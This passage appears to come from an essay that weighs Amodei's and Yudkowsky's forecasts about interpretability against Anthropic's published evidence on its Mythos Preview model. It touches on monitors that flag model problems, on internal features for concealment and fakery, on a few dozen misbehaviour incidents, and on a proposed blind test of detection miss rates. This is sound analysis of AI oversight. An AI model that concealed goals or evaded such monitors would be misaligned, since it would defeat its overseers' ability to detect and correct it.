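Amodei's goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027 is more demanding, and the published evidence doesn't show that Anthropic has met it. The monitors used on Mythos Preview did find some problems by themselves, which is progress. But judging whether Anthropic has met the goal would require knowing how many problems a model had and what share the tools detected. For the most serious incidents, Anthropic's published evidence mainly shows researchers using interpretability to explain behaviour that had already been discovered.

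Anthropic could test interpretability on the few dozen incidents with Mythos Preview. It could mix those transcripts with ordinary ones, give the activations to analysts who didn't know which were which, and publish the share of incidents they missed. This would measure the miss rate on flaws that nobody had planted. The rate would apply only to misbehaviour obvious enough for someone to have noticed already, and it would have a wide margin of error because it would be based on a few dozen cases from versions of one model.

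Amodei's longer-term bet, on an "MRI for AI", isn't due until 2030 at the earliest. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 wasn't close to being able to replace its research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. By that standard, the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Amodei said could arrive as early as 2026 had not arrived by the middle of that year, so interpretability has a little more time than his earliest date would have allowed.

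Yudkowsky's 2021 forecast was about what researchers would be able to say when a dangerous AGI arrived, so nobody can judge yet whether it was right. Anthropic has answered a version of his question for Mythos Preview, judging that the model has no significant, coherent misaligned goals. Yudkowsky expected that interpretability could not supply such an answer, and most of the support for Anthropic's judgement came from the model's behaviour.

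Yudkowsky's Manifold question on whether anyone will find an internal pattern whose meaning would have been unfamiliar in 2006 closes at the end of 2026. The features that Anthropic used to assess its models wouldn't count, because they represent guilt, fakery, concealment and other ideas that were familiar long before 2006. They were useful to the people deciding how far to trust the model because they were familiar, so Yudkowsky could win his bet in the same year that interpretability became a routine part of releasing a model.
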